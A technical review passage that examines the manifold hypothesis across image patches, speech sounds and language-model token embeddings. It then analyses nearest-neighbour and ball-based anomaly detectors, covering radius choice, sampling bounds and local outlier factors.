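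Low intrinsic dimension alone does not explain why clean patches are easy to predict, because whitening should then have done little harm. The uneven spread of the variance matters more. The harm is still compatible with the manifold hypothesis if real patches lie only near a manifold, since whitening inflates the thin directions until none are thin. But the useful structure is then a layer that is long in a few directions and thin in the rest, and a flat, cigar-shaped cloud with no manifold inside it has that structure too.

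Several other papers from 2026 support this reading:

- *What kills v-prediction?* (2026) reports that predicting velocity works when the patches keep only their leading directions, and gets worse as the minor ones come back.
- *PixelU* (2026) describes the same imbalance in terms of detail. Photographs have little power at the finest scales, while static has equal power at all of them.
- *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts that a network whose bottleneck passes m of D directions must lose a share (D − m)/D of the static. The predicted error was 0.833 and the measured error 0.834.

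Whether a network fails to predict noisy targets also depends on its design. The noise is already in the input, so the network does not have to carry it through every layer if it has another route to the output. Liang and colleagues added a direct connection from input to output, controlled by a single learned number, and the FID for predicting velocity fell from 139.83 to 9.99. Widening the vectors that the network passes from layer to layer also made velocity prediction work. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that larger models can predict velocity in more directions.

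Width may not be the whole explanation, however. *PixelART* (2026), which splits pictures into layers, used a network wider than its patches. With that network, predicting velocity worked, but the reconstructions were still 2.71 decibels less accurate than those from predicting the clean picture. *PixelART* attributes the gap to a mismatch with the data manifold. Uneven variance could explain the gap equally well, since a wide network still has to learn to reproduce noise in hundreds of directions.

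If eight directions hold 90% of the variance, they also account for 90% of the average squared distance between two randomly chosen patches. When Liang and colleagues reconstructed an image from these eight directions, they kept the outline of a mountain but recovered its texture only as they added more directions. A patch with normal shading but the wrong texture can therefore lie very close to normal patches, so a detector that measures distance in pixels may miss it.

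## Evidence from speech and text

The manifold hypothesis has a better physical basis for speech than for images, because a voice always comes from the same few organs, while a photograph can show any number of objects. Text consists of discrete symbols, so the hypothesis makes sense for it only after a model has turned the symbols into vectors.

### A vocal tract with few moving parts

In a vowel, the vocal folds produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of its frequencies and weaken others. The simplest model of this filter is a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. A tube 17 centimetres long resonates near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz, and changing its length moves all the resonances together. If we record how strongly the tube passes each of 1,000 frequencies, we get a point in 1,000 dimensions, but the points for all lengths form a curve. The curve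 bends a lot because a narrow peak affects different coordinates as it moves to a new frequency, just as the moving edge did in images.

Jansen and Niyogi (2013), in *Intrinsic Spectral Analysis*, analysed a simple physical model of the vocal tract and showed that its spectra lie on low-dimensional manifolds in an infinite-dimensional function space. This result covers only how the vocal tract filters sound. A recording also depends on the sound that enters the vocal tract and on the microphone or telephone line, so one cannot simply calculate the position of the tongue and lips from the signal. Jansen and Niyogi instead wrote an algorithm that learns coordinates for the manifold from unlabelled audio. These coordinates separated speech sounds better than an ordinary spectrogram and depended less on the speaker.

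The tongue has at least eight major muscle groups, and parts of a single muscle can contract almost independently. But Kirkham and Strycharczuk (2026), in *A low-dimensional dynamical basis for tongue shape control*, found that a few patterns account for most of its movement in vowels. They used ultrasound recordings of 36 English speakers saying "bid", "bed", "bad", "bud" and "bod", and removed differences in the size, position and rotation of the tongue. Three patterns accounted for 75.1% of the remaining variance: front to back, high to low, and a finer movement of the tip. The third accounted for only 10%, and leaving it out hardly changed their model of the movement. Several earlier studies of vowels had found two patterns.

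The remaining quarter of the variance comes largely from differences in resting tongue shape between speakers. These differences are normal too, so a manifold for all speakers needs more dimensions than a manifold for one. Five short vowels also leave out most of the tongue-tip movement in consonants. *ARTI-6* (2025) covers speech more generally with six numbers, one for each of six regions of the vocal tract seen in magnetic resonance imaging. These numbers describe a single moment of speech, and a sentence is a path through the six-dimensional space, so the dimension of a set of recordings grows with their length. Estimates for single sounds are therefore of little use for whole sentences.

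### Measured dimensions of speech sounds

Two early estimates of the dimension of speech, by the same three researchers, seem to conflict. Alder, Togneri and Attikiouzel (1991), in *Dimension of the speech space*, tested an estimator on known manifolds, applied it to speech, and concluded that speech is "not discernibly a low-dimensional manifold at all" and more plausibly fills a region of the surrounding space. A year later, Togneri, Alder and Attikiouzel (1992), in *Dimension and structure of the speech space*, reported that a curved four-dimensional manifold approximates the paths that speech takes. Both findings can be right if speech forms a thick layer around a four-dimensional surface, because the apparent dimension of such a layer depends on the scale at which it is measured.

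The 1992 study found no evidence that different kinds of speech sound have different dimensions. Ager, Cvetković and Sollich (2013), in *Phoneme Classification in High-Dimensional Linear Feature Domains*, did find a difference, but they used raw audio. They took the middle 64 milliseconds (1,024 samples) of every example of each phoneme in a standard collection of American English and scaled the segments to the same overall strength. Three estimators gave mostly consistent results: around 10 dimensions for semivowels and nasals such as "m", and many more for fricatives such as "f". All the estimates were well below the number of linear dimensions needed to capture 90% of the energy, which suggests that the data are curved.

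The high figure for fricatives fits the way people make them. A fricative is the hiss of turbulent air, and the turbulence differs every time. Two recordings of "f" by the same speaker with the mouth in the same position therefore have unrelated waveforms, but their spectra, averaged over a short time, are almost the same. Because the mouth has few moving parts, the shape of the spectrum varies along few dimensions, while the waveform varies along many. If a detector measures distance between raw waveforms, every new "f" may be far from all the old ones.

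Ager and colleagues tried Isomap and locally linear embedding on the speech segments, but neither method showed a clear dimension. To find out why, they drew about 1,000 random points, roughly the number of examples they had per phoneme, from spheres of various dimensions. The points covered a five-dimensional sphere adequately, but not one with as many dimensions as the phonemes. They estimated that each extra dimension multiplies the number of examples needed by about four. At that rate, ten dimensions would need about a million examples of each phoneme, and sixty would need about 10³⁶. They gave up on using the manifolds and fitted ordinary probability models instead.

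Manifold methods are more promising when researchers first reduce the audio to a summary of its spectrum. In *Manifold Learning-based Feature Transformation for Phone Classification*, Errity, McKenna and Kirkpatrick summarised each 40-millisecond frame of speech in 19 numbers, compressed these further with several methods, and trained a classifier to tell ten vowels apart. With five Isomap coordinates, the classifier got 48.2% of the test frames right, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the original numbers and principal components (the linear directions of greatest variance) did better, and they needed more than 12 dimensions. Average accuracy over one to five dimensions was 43.6% for Isomap, 38.3% for principal components and 32.2% for the original numbers.

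This is reasonable evidence that the vowels lie near a curved surface, because the flat and curved coordinates used the same data and the same number of dimensions. The advantage almost vanishes above five dimensions, where Isomap averages 47.5% and both alternatives average 47.0%. With only 500 test frames, chance alone could produce that gap. In *Semi-supervised learning of speech sounds*, Jansen and Niyogi (2007) found a similar benefit when few examples have labels. A method that followed the shape of the data classified phonemes better than methods that only looked for clusters, which suggests that phonemes occupy long or bent regions rather than compact clumps.

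### Noise, echoes and other voices

Most of these measurements used clean recordings of one speaker at a time. Microphone noise changes every audio sample independently, so it adds variation in all dimensions. A second voice adds structured variation. If the recordings of one speaker form a manifold of dimension d, the sums of two such recordings form a set of dimension up to 2d, and recordings of a room full of speakers may need many times d dimensions. An interfering sound as strong as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels) can move a recording as far as the speech is from silence. At 40 decibels, the shift is a hundredth as large.

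Echoes add no dimensions to clean speech if the speaker, the microphone and the room stay fixed, because each clean recording then produces exactly one echoing recording. Moving the speaker around the room adds at most three dimensions. In *Semi-Supervised Sound Source Localization Based on Manifold Regularization*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Talmon and Gannot (2015) located a speaker from two microphones. They used a long list of numbers to describe how the room transmits sound to one microphone compared with the other, and argued that in a fixed room this list varies only with the speaker's position. Their method outperformed two others in simulated rooms, which supports the argument but does not measure the dimension of echoing speech.

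Two things complicate this picture in practice. A short segment picks up echoes of the sounds before it, so a 64-millisecond piece of "m" contains the fading end of the previous vowel and varies in more ways than one without echoes. The room also changes from one user to the next, and a wake-word detector, a program that listens for one spoken phrase, has to accept the phrase in rooms it has no recordings from.

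In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) studied WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two networks that learn from unlabelled speech and compute vectors for each short frame of audio. They added interference to 918 clean utterances and applied a version of the Levina–Bickel estimator to the vectors at each of 12 layers. The table shows how much the estimated dimension rose, with 50 neighbours per frame.

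| Interference | WavLM, 0 dB | WavLM, 40 dB | wav2vec 2.0, 0 dB | wav2vec 2.0, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Babble of voices | 3.0 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| One other speaker | 4.9 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial noise | 12.4 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1.7 |

Adversarial noise is a disturbance optimised to upset the network, in this case by pushing the last layer's vectors as far as possible from their clean values. It raised the estimate most, though strong babble and a second speaker also raised it substantially. The row for random noise is misleading at 0 decibels, because the noise probably never became as loud as the speech. The noise had a fixed strength, which the experimenters reduced where necessary but never increased, and in a separate set of results the figures for 0 and 10 decibels are almost identical.

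Babble raised WavLM's estimate less than wav2vec 2.0's, perhaps because WavLM's training includes overlapping speech while wav2vec 2.0 trains on clean speech. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues interpret a higher estimate as a less compact neighbourhood around each frame, not as a measurement of the manifold's dimension. This is sensible, since the theorem on dimension across layers shows how far the estimate can diverge from the dimension. A simple classifier using the estimates from all 12 layers could still separate adversarial from ordinary interference, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 1.00, and did worst when the interference was faint. It was trained on examples of both kinds, which a one-class detector would not have. The disturbances did not include echoes.

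Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged WavLM's vectors over each utterance and found the directions of greatest variance. The main direction follows pitch and related traits such as gender, and other directions correlate with loudness and noise. Speakers therefore differ partly along a few smooth directions, but the averaged vector also reflects how noisy the recording was.

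### Three kinds of vectors for text

Language models break text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and three different objects in these models could satisfy or violate the manifold hypothesis:

- **Token embeddings** are the rows of a fixed table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence.
- **Hidden states** are the vectors that later layers compute for each token in its context. The hidden state for "bank" depends on whether the preceding words are about rivers or money.
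- **Document vectors** represent a whole text as a single point, for instance by averaging its hidden states or taking the last one.

A finding about one of these objects need not hold for the others. The most direct test concerns the table of token embeddings.

### Counting neighbours in the token table

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang test one token at a time:

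1. Compute the distance from the token to every other token in the table.
2. Count how many tokens lie within a radius r, for increasing values of r.
3. Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On an evenly filled manifold, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension.
4. Look for a change of slope at a radius smaller than the assumed reach. If a change is too large to be a likely accident, with a probability below 0.001, reject the manifold for that token.

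In a long, narrow strip, the slope falls from 2 for small balls to 1 for balls wider than the strip. Noise around a curve produces the same pattern, so rejecting every change of slope might be too strict. Robinson and co-authors therefore also test a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which every point of a base manifold carries a small space. The strip is an example, because every point along it carries a short line across it. In a fibre bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows, but it may not rise. The slope does rise, for example, at a point on a thread that leads into a square, because small balls contain only thread and larger ones include part of the square.

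They ran the tests on four open models, with these results:

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

All four models have tokens where the tests reject the manifold hypothesis, and all but Pythia have tokens where they reject the fibre bundle hypothesis. Llemma's median estimated dimension of 4,096 equals the number of coordinates in its vectors, so the estimate is probably capped at that number.

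Robinson and co-authors suggest that some of the irregular tokens are words with several meanings. "Affect", "monitor" and "wins" can each be a noun or a verb, and the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis for all three in one of the models. But it also rejects the hypothesis for "Malaysian", "donor" and "Thankfully", which are less obviously ambiguous. Checking the explanation would require comparing the share of ambiguous words among irregular tokens with the share among ordinary tokens.

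### How much the rejections prove

If the probabilities were uncorrected, tens of thousands of tests at a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50 rejections by chance for GPT2, 32 each for Llemma and Mistral, and 50 for Pythia, close to the observed 68, 33, 40 and 54. The paper states that the smallest probability it gives for each test allows for multiple testing. Even without that correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tokens would leave one to three tokens in each model at which the manifold hypothesis is rejected. The fibre bundle hypothesis would be rejected at only one token in GPT2 and at none in Llemma or Mistral.

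The lists of rejected tokens are another reason for caution. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, yet no token appears on both lists apart from a few unidentified characters. Robinson and co-authors conclude that training affects each model differently, but accidental rejections would also differ from model to model. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that the dimension around a token is similar across language models. Both findings can hold if models share the broad pattern of dimensions and differ only in the rare sharp irregularities, or if many of the irregularities are accidents.

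The test also treats the tokens as random draws from a continuous distribution, but the table lists the whole vocabulary, so there are no further tokens to sample. The theorem behind the test describes small radii, and at larger radii the plot is straight only if the tokens are evenly spread. Suppose the tokens lie on a flat plane, with 100 per unit of area and another 100 crowded into a disc of radius 0.1. Around the centre of the disc, the plot's slope is 2 up to a radius of 0.1, drops almost to 0, and then climbs back towards 2. The test could reject both a manifold and a fibre bundle, though every token lies on a plane. Such crowding is realistic, since Lee et al. report that tokens with low estimated dimension often form clusters with related meanings.

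A rejection is also consistent with a manifold that bends more sharply than the assumed reach allows. Robinson and co-authors chose that reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The variation in local dimension, which they take as evidence against a single manifold, is consistent with a union of manifolds of different dimensions.

The results are still evidence against treating the table as a smooth surface of constant dimension. At small radii, the middle half of GPT2's tokens have estimated dimensions from 20 to 531. Estimator error is large in this range, but it is unlikely to account for all of the spread.

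### From single tokens to sequences

Robinson and co-authors argue that context cannot reliably smooth out the irregularities. The set of possible two-token sequences is the product of the table with itself, so the dimensions add. If the dimension is 5 near one token and 50 near another, it is 10 near a sequence that repeats the first token and 100 near one that repeats the second, so the set of sequences has no single dimension either. They also prove that a typical transformer, the network design behind most language models, carries the structure of the token sequences over into its output, given enough output tokens. For Mistral, with an estimated dimension of 48 and a context of 4,096 tokens, 97 output tokens are enough. They therefore predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they do not test this on actual answers.

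Gromov (2023) estimated the dimension of embeddings of n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. The estimates were close to 9 for both Russian and English, whatever the length of the sequence. If words varied independently and the embedding kept all of them, longer sequences would have more dimensions. The constant estimate suggests that words depend strongly on one another, or that the estimators saturate. Gromov interprets the non-integer values as a sign that language forms a fractal, a shape with structure at every scale. This does not follow from the values alone, since the Levina–Bickel method also returned 2.1 for a Swiss roll, which is a smooth two-dimensional surface.

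Estimates of the dimension of hidden states describe the spacing between prompts, so hidden states require a different kind of evidence. Looking beyond the nearest neighbours does not help. Schulte and Rügamer still found the misleading rise in the early layers when they averaged over a range of distances, from comparing a prompt's second neighbour with its first up to comparing its 64th with its 32nd.

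Researchers have more success when they follow a single quantity through the hidden states. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues cite a finding that features in language models lie on curved, low-dimensional manifolds, which attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) transform as part of the computation. Suppose, for example, that a model has to track how many characters it has printed on a line of text, from 1 to 80. If it placed the 80 values along a straight line, neighbouring values would be close together unless the line were very long. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbours farther apart without going far from the origin. Averaging the hidden states for each count would reveal the curve.

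Such a curve is a manifold in the ordinary sense. It is better evidence of smooth structure than a dimension estimate because we can see which quantity varies along it. But it describes only one quantity, after averaging has removed the others. The hidden state also reflects the prompt's topic, grammar and wording, and a smooth curve for the character count does not show that all these together vary in only a few directions.

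The results for tokens and n-grams do not carry over to document vectors, which are the natural choice for detecting unusual texts because each text is one point. Averaging 100 token vectors gives each token a weight of only one hundredth, so a single irregular token barely changes the result. Averaging can also raise the dimension. If each token could vary independently in five directions, the averages could vary in up to 500 directions or as many as the vector has coordinates, whichever is smaller. Only the constraints that grammar and meaning place on real texts would keep the dimension low, and the strength of those constraints depends on the collection. A set of weather reports is likely to have far fewer dimensions than a set of novels.

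## Anomalies as points outside small balls around the training data

An anomaly detector cannot measure the distance from a new point to the data manifold, because it has only training examples. A simple substitute is to draw a ball of radius r around every training example and flag a new point if it lies outside all the balls. The anomaly score is then the distance from the new point to its nearest training example, and r is the threshold. *DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) builds a one-class classification method on this rule.

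### Why small balls might work

Goyal and colleagues assume that typical data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, that the training examples cover this manifold well, and that straight-line distance is a good way to compare nearby points.

We can expect anomalies just outside a small ball around a normal example because the data manifold has low dimension. When its dimension d is much smaller than the ambient dimension D, a random step from a normal example points almost entirely off the manifold, so a short step of length r ends almost r away from it. Steps along the manifold lead to other normal points, however long the steps are. The rule accepts those points only if they are close to some training example, so it needs training data that covers the manifold well.

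Between close neighbours, straight-line distance is almost the same as distance along the manifold because, by Federer's formula, a manifold of reach τ departs from its tangent plane by at most about t²/(2τ) over a step of length t. If the reach is 1, a step of 0.05 departs by at most 0.00125, a fortieth of its length, while a step of 0.5 can depart by a quarter of its length. Over longer ranges, straight-line distance can be much shorter than distance along the manifold, as on the Swiss roll.

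### A rule from 1980

The rule is older than the manifold hypothesis in machine learning. Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, used a union of balls to estimate the support of a distribution. Saavedra-Nieves (2014) credits this estimator to both Chevalier in 1976 and Devroye and Wise. The estimator assumes nothing about the shape of the support, which may be a solid region of full dimension. The manifold hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a realistic number of balls could be enough to cover the support.

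As the number of examples n grows, the radius r has to shrink to zero, but not too quickly. If r stayed fixed, the rule would never reject anomalies closer than r to the data. If r shrinks too quickly, the rule keeps rejecting normal points. For example, with n random examples on a loop of length 1, each ball covers a stretch of length 2r, so a new normal point is outside all of them with probability (1 − 2r)ⁿ, or about e^(−2nr). If r is 1/n, this false-alarm rate stays near 14% as n grows. It goes to zero only if n × r grows without limit. For a d-dimensional manifold, n × rᵈ has to grow without limit.

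### One hundred examples on a circle

If 100 training examples are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring examples are 0.063 apart, so every point on the circle is within 0.0314 of an example. With r set to 0.05, the rule accepts the whole circle.

The rule also accepts points slightly off the circle. Directly outside or inside a training example, a point can be up to 0.05 from the circle. Midway between two neighbouring examples, both are about 0.0314 away to the side, so by Pythagoras's theorem the limit drops to about √(0.05² − 0.0314²), or 0.039. The accepted region is therefore a ring with scalloped edges. The rule rejects the centre of the circle, which is 1 away from every example, or 20 times the radius of the balls.

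Even spacing makes the problem look easier than it is. With 100 random training examples, some gaps would be much wider, and the rule would flag about 20% of normal points. Reducing that to 1% would take about 290 random examples.

### One ball around everything

A detector can use one large ball instead of many small ones. Support vector data description, which Tax and Duin published in 2004, finds the smallest ball that encloses the typical data, usually leaving out a few outlying points. For the circle, this ball is a disc of radius 1, which has more than five times the area of the scalloped ring, so the detector accepts the centre. If the score is the distance from the middle of the ball, the centre even counts as the most normal point.

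*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) describes the one-class support vector machine, which looks for a simple region that excludes a chosen share of normal points. It defines the region with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. With the common Gaussian kernel, similarity falls with distance along a bell curve whose width the user chooses. The detector adds up a new point's similarities to certain training examples and accepts the point if the total is high enough.

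On the circle, whether the detector accepts the centre depends on the kernel's width. At a width of 1 it accepts the centre, because the centre's average similarity to the 100 examples is 0.61, while the examples' average similarity to one another is only 0.47. Below a width of about 0.6 it rejects the centre, and at very small widths it behaves much like the ball rule. The width therefore has to be chosen, just as the radius does in the ball rule.

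However, small balls do not always solve the problem of a hole in the data. *Antimodes and Graphical Anomaly Exploration via Adaptive Depth Quantile Functions* (Chandler and Polonik, 2022) simulates 100 normal points in 30 dimensions, all between 1/3 and 1 from the origin, and places six anomalies in the hole, about 0.27 from the origin. A single ball enclosing the normal points accepts all six anomalies, and small balls around each normal point would probably do no better. In 30 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so points at distances a and b from the origin are typically about √(a² + b²) apart. An anomaly in the hole has a smaller a than any normal point, so it tends to be closer to the normal points than they are to each other. The data fill all 30 dimensions, and 100 examples are far too few to cover the region they occupy.

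### Which radii preserve the shape

*Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004; journal version 2008) gives conditions under which a union of balls around the examples has the same homology as the manifold, meaning the same number of separate pieces and the same number of holes of each dimension. It proves that this holds for balls of radius r if every point of the manifold is within r/2 of an example and r is less than √(3/5), or about 0.77, times the reach. The union can then shrink continuously onto the manifold without tearing or closing a hole.

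For random examples spread evenly over the manifold, and r below half the reach, they also calculated how many are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have more than

β₁ × (ln β₂ + ln(1/δ)),

where β₁ is the volume of the manifold divided by that of a flat d-dimensional ball of radius r/4, and β₂ is the same with r/8. (Both also include a small correction for curvature.) For the unit circle, r = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives about 2,300 examples. About 1,300 would in fact do, so the bound is fairly good in one dimension. With even spacing, 126 would be enough.

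Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy*, sharpened the conditions and allowed for noise. Let g be the sampling gap, the largest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest example, and let σ be the largest distance from any example to the manifold. A suitable radius exists if g + √2 × σ is at most (√2 − 1)τ, or about 0.41τ, and any r in the range

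½ × (τ + g ± √(2(τ − σ)² − (τ + g)²))

will then work. For the 100 evenly spaced examples on the circle, this allows every radius from 0.032 to just under 1. If g and σ are both 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.23 and 0.87. If both are about 0.17, only 0.59 remains.

These conditions also cover sets that are not manifolds, such as a filled shape. For manifolds without noise, Attali and colleagues relaxed the limit on the gap from 0.41 to 0.59 of the reach. Niyogi and colleagues' earlier result corresponds to 0.39. The new limits cannot be improved in general, because Attali and colleagues constructed data for which every radius fails as soon as the limits are exceeded. The data are samples from many rings of slightly different sizes, arranged so that by the time the balls close a false hole in one ring, another has opened elsewhere.

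A radius can preserve the shape and still be too large for detecting anomalies. At r = 0.95, the balls on the circle cover almost every point between 0.05 and 1.95 from the centre. Their union is still a ring with one hole, as the theorem requires, but a detector using it would accept a point 0.9 away from the circle. Anomaly detection therefore adds a third condition, that r is smaller than the distance from the anomalies of interest to their nearest training example.

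### When no radius works

The radius thus has to be larger than the sampling gap and smaller than both the reach and the distance to the anomalies. Noise raises the lower limit. If a camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture, two pictures of the same scene are about 0.01 × √(2 × 3,072), or 0.78, apart. A smaller radius would flag nearly every new picture, even if the training set contained every possible scene.

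The earlier picture with a black left half and a white right half shows how the limits can conflict. Moving its edge by one pixel moves the picture's point by 9.8. Suppose that the training set contains every whole-pixel position of the edge. A camera may also record an edge that falls halfway through a column of pixels, which then comes out grey. That picture is normal, but it is 4.9 from its two nearest examples, so r must be at least 4.9. The reach, even after rounding off the corners of the path, is at most 4.9. A ball of this radius also contains the point of a picture in which eight black pixels have turned white, since that change also moves the point by 4.9. No radius works if the detector should find a spot of that size.

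Collecting more data narrows the sampling gap, but how fast depends on the intrinsic dimension. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, give a short argument for the best possible rate. If N balls of radius g cover the manifold, their volumes must add up to at least the manifold's volume, so N × gᵈ cannot fall below some constant. The gap therefore shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d). *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016) notes that some carefully placed points achieve this rate, while random points do slightly worse. Reznikov and Saff show that the largest gap between random points on a smooth closed manifold of volume V approaches

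(V × ln N / (v_d × N))^(1/d),

where v_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. On the unit circle this is π × ln N / N.

The middle column of the table shows how much of the gap remains after a thousandfold increase in data if the gap shrinks at the best possible rate. The last column gives the estimated number of random examples needed to bring the gap on a unit sphere below 0.59 times the reach, the limit that Attali and colleagues found for manifolds.

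| Intrinsic dimension | Gap left after 1,000 times more data | Random examples needed on a unit sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | about 45 |
| 10 | 50% | about 23,000 |
| 30 | 79% | about 10 billion |

The estimates in the last column apply to a sphere, which is the most gently curved closed surface for its size. They also ensure only that balls of some radius around the training data recover the sphere's shape. If the anomalies are closer to the sphere than that radius, the rule needs far more examples.

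Users can relax the first condition by accepting some false alarms, because the largest gap is a worst case and most normal points lie closer to an example. For instance, they can set r so that 95% of held-back normal examples fall inside the balls. The benefit is limited because, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the radius still shrinks only as N^(−1/d).

### Measurements on pictures of known geometry

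Koulakis and Seibold tested how quickly more data helps on two sets of images whose intrinsic dimension they knew. One has 196,608 pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart that vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other has 92,160 pictures of 20 objects photographed on a turntable, with rotation and size changes added by computer. Each picture consists of 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension is 4 for the shapes and 3 for the objects.

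One experiment held back 500 pictures, fitted a flat patch to the training examples nearest each one, and recorded the largest distance from a held-back picture to its patch. This distance falls roughly as n^(−a), where n is the number of training examples. The table compares the measured exponent a with two theoretical rates, one from Genovese and colleagues and the other from later work by Fefferman and colleagues on fitting manifolds to noisy data.

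| Data | Dimension d | Genovese, 2/(2 + d) | Fefferman, 1/d | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Torus | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Shapes, one factor | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Shapes, two factors | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Shapes, three factors | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Shapes, four factors | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Objects | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

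Koulakis and Seibold conclude that the rate 1/d describes their measurements better. That is true for the shapes with three or four factors and for the objects, but most of the measured rates are not very close to either rate. For the objects, a thousand times more data would cut the error to 31% of its original size, whereas the rate 1/d predicts 10%. The error of an autoencoder trained on the shapes with four factors fell even more slowly, with an exponent of 0.11, though a single exponent described its errors poorly.

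On the sphere and the torus, the error fell faster than either theory predicts, and the tangent approximation suggests why. Approximating a smooth surface with a flat patch gives an error of about the square of the patch's width. The width shrinks as n^(−1/d), so the error should fall as n^(−2/d). For d = 2, this gives an exponent of 1, close to the measured 0.91 and 0.82.

Pictures did worse, perhaps partly because of their sharp edges. When an edge moves by k pixels, the point representing the picture moves a distance proportional to √k, not k. The distance to nearby examples then shrinks only as n^(−1/(2d)) for n examples and d factors, which gives exponents of 0.50 for one factor, 0.25 for two and 0.17 for three. This fits the results for the objects and for shapes with one or two factors, but shapes with three or four factors did better than predicted. The ball rule would improve just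 as slowly, because it relies on distances to examples and has no fitted patch to help.

Koulakis and Seibold also measured the reach of these image families, but the results were unstable, since a few unreliable pairs of points can change the estimate greatly. Sampling the rotations and positions more finely did not necessarily help, because at a fixed resolution the differences between neighbouring pictures then mostly reflect rounding to the pixel grid. If the reach is hard to measure for computer-generated pictures with four factors, a user has little hope of measuring it for ordinary photographs. The upper limit on r is therefore mainly of theoretical use, and the practical way to set r is with held-back examples.

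### Uneven sampling

A single radius also works well only if the training examples are about equally dense everywhere. Suppose normal data lie along a line, with examples 0.01 apart on the left half and 0.1 apart on the right. The radius must be at least 0.05 for the rule to accept the whole right half. On the left half, the rule then accepts a point 0.04 off the line, even though that is four times the spacing between examples there.

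Even when the data are evenly spread, chance leaves clumps and gaps. With random examples on a line, about 5% of normal points are more than three times as far from their nearest example as the average normal point. A common remedy is to score each point by its distance to the k-th nearest example. For the tenth nearest example, the distance that 5% of normal points exceed falls to about 1.6 times the average. *Clustered Hierarchical Anomaly and Outlier Detection Algorithms* (Ishaq, Howard and Daniels, 2021) describes an equivalent rule that flags a point if fewer than a set number of other points lie within a fixed distance of it. The ball rule is the case where that number is one.

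Requiring several neighbours also protects against mistakes in the training data. If one faulty part gets into a collection of normal parts, the ball rule accepts every part with a similar fault. With k = 5, it accepts them only if the collection contains at least five such parts. The same applies when a detector searches for anomalies within a collection. Five of the six anomalies that Chandler and Polonik placed in the hole sit close together, so with k up to 4 each of them has enough close neighbours to look normal. But a larger k makes the detector less sensitive to small departures from the manifold, because the k-th neighbour of a normal point is farther away and the threshold has to be higher.

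The k-th-neighbour distance does not solve the problem of the line with two densities, because normal points on the right half still score about ten times higher than those on the left. The local outlier factor addresses this by comparing a point with its neighbours:

1. Find the k nearest training examples to the new point.
2. Measure the distance to each of them. If a neighbour is closer to the new point than to its own k-th nearest example, use the larger distance instead, which keeps very small distances from distorting the result.
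3. Average these distances and take the reciprocal, which gives the local density around the new point.
4. Compute the local density around each neighbour in the same way, average these densities, and divide by the density around the new point.

A result near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, while a much larger result means it is more isolated than they are.

A simplified version, with k = 1 and without the adjustment in step 2, divides the distance from the new point to its nearest example by the distance from that example to its own nearest example. On the line, a normal point midway between two examples on the right half scores 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the anomaly 0.04 off the left half scores 0.04/0.01 = 4. One threshold now separates them, although the anomaly is closer to the training data.

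The comparison can mislead where the density changes abruptly. Suppose a normal point lies just to the right of the dense half, 0.05 from its last example. That example has a neighbour only 0.01 away, so the point scores 5, higher than the real anomaly. A larger k reduces the effect but does not remove it. The method also needs enough examples to estimate density in every region, so it cannot recover a region with no training examples.

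If the examples are too sparse, a point's nearest neighbours may lie on a different part of the manifold. For example, if two parallel lines are 0.1 apart and each has examples every 0.5 along it, a point's nearest example is often on the other line. Wang, Saligrama and Castañón (2011), in *Structural Similarity and Distance in Learning*, respond by assuming more about the structure of the data. They look for a representation in which each normal point is a combination of others from the same low-dimensional structure, and take into account how badly a new point fits that representation. This lets the detector accept normal points in wide gaps between examples, but only if the assumed structure is right.

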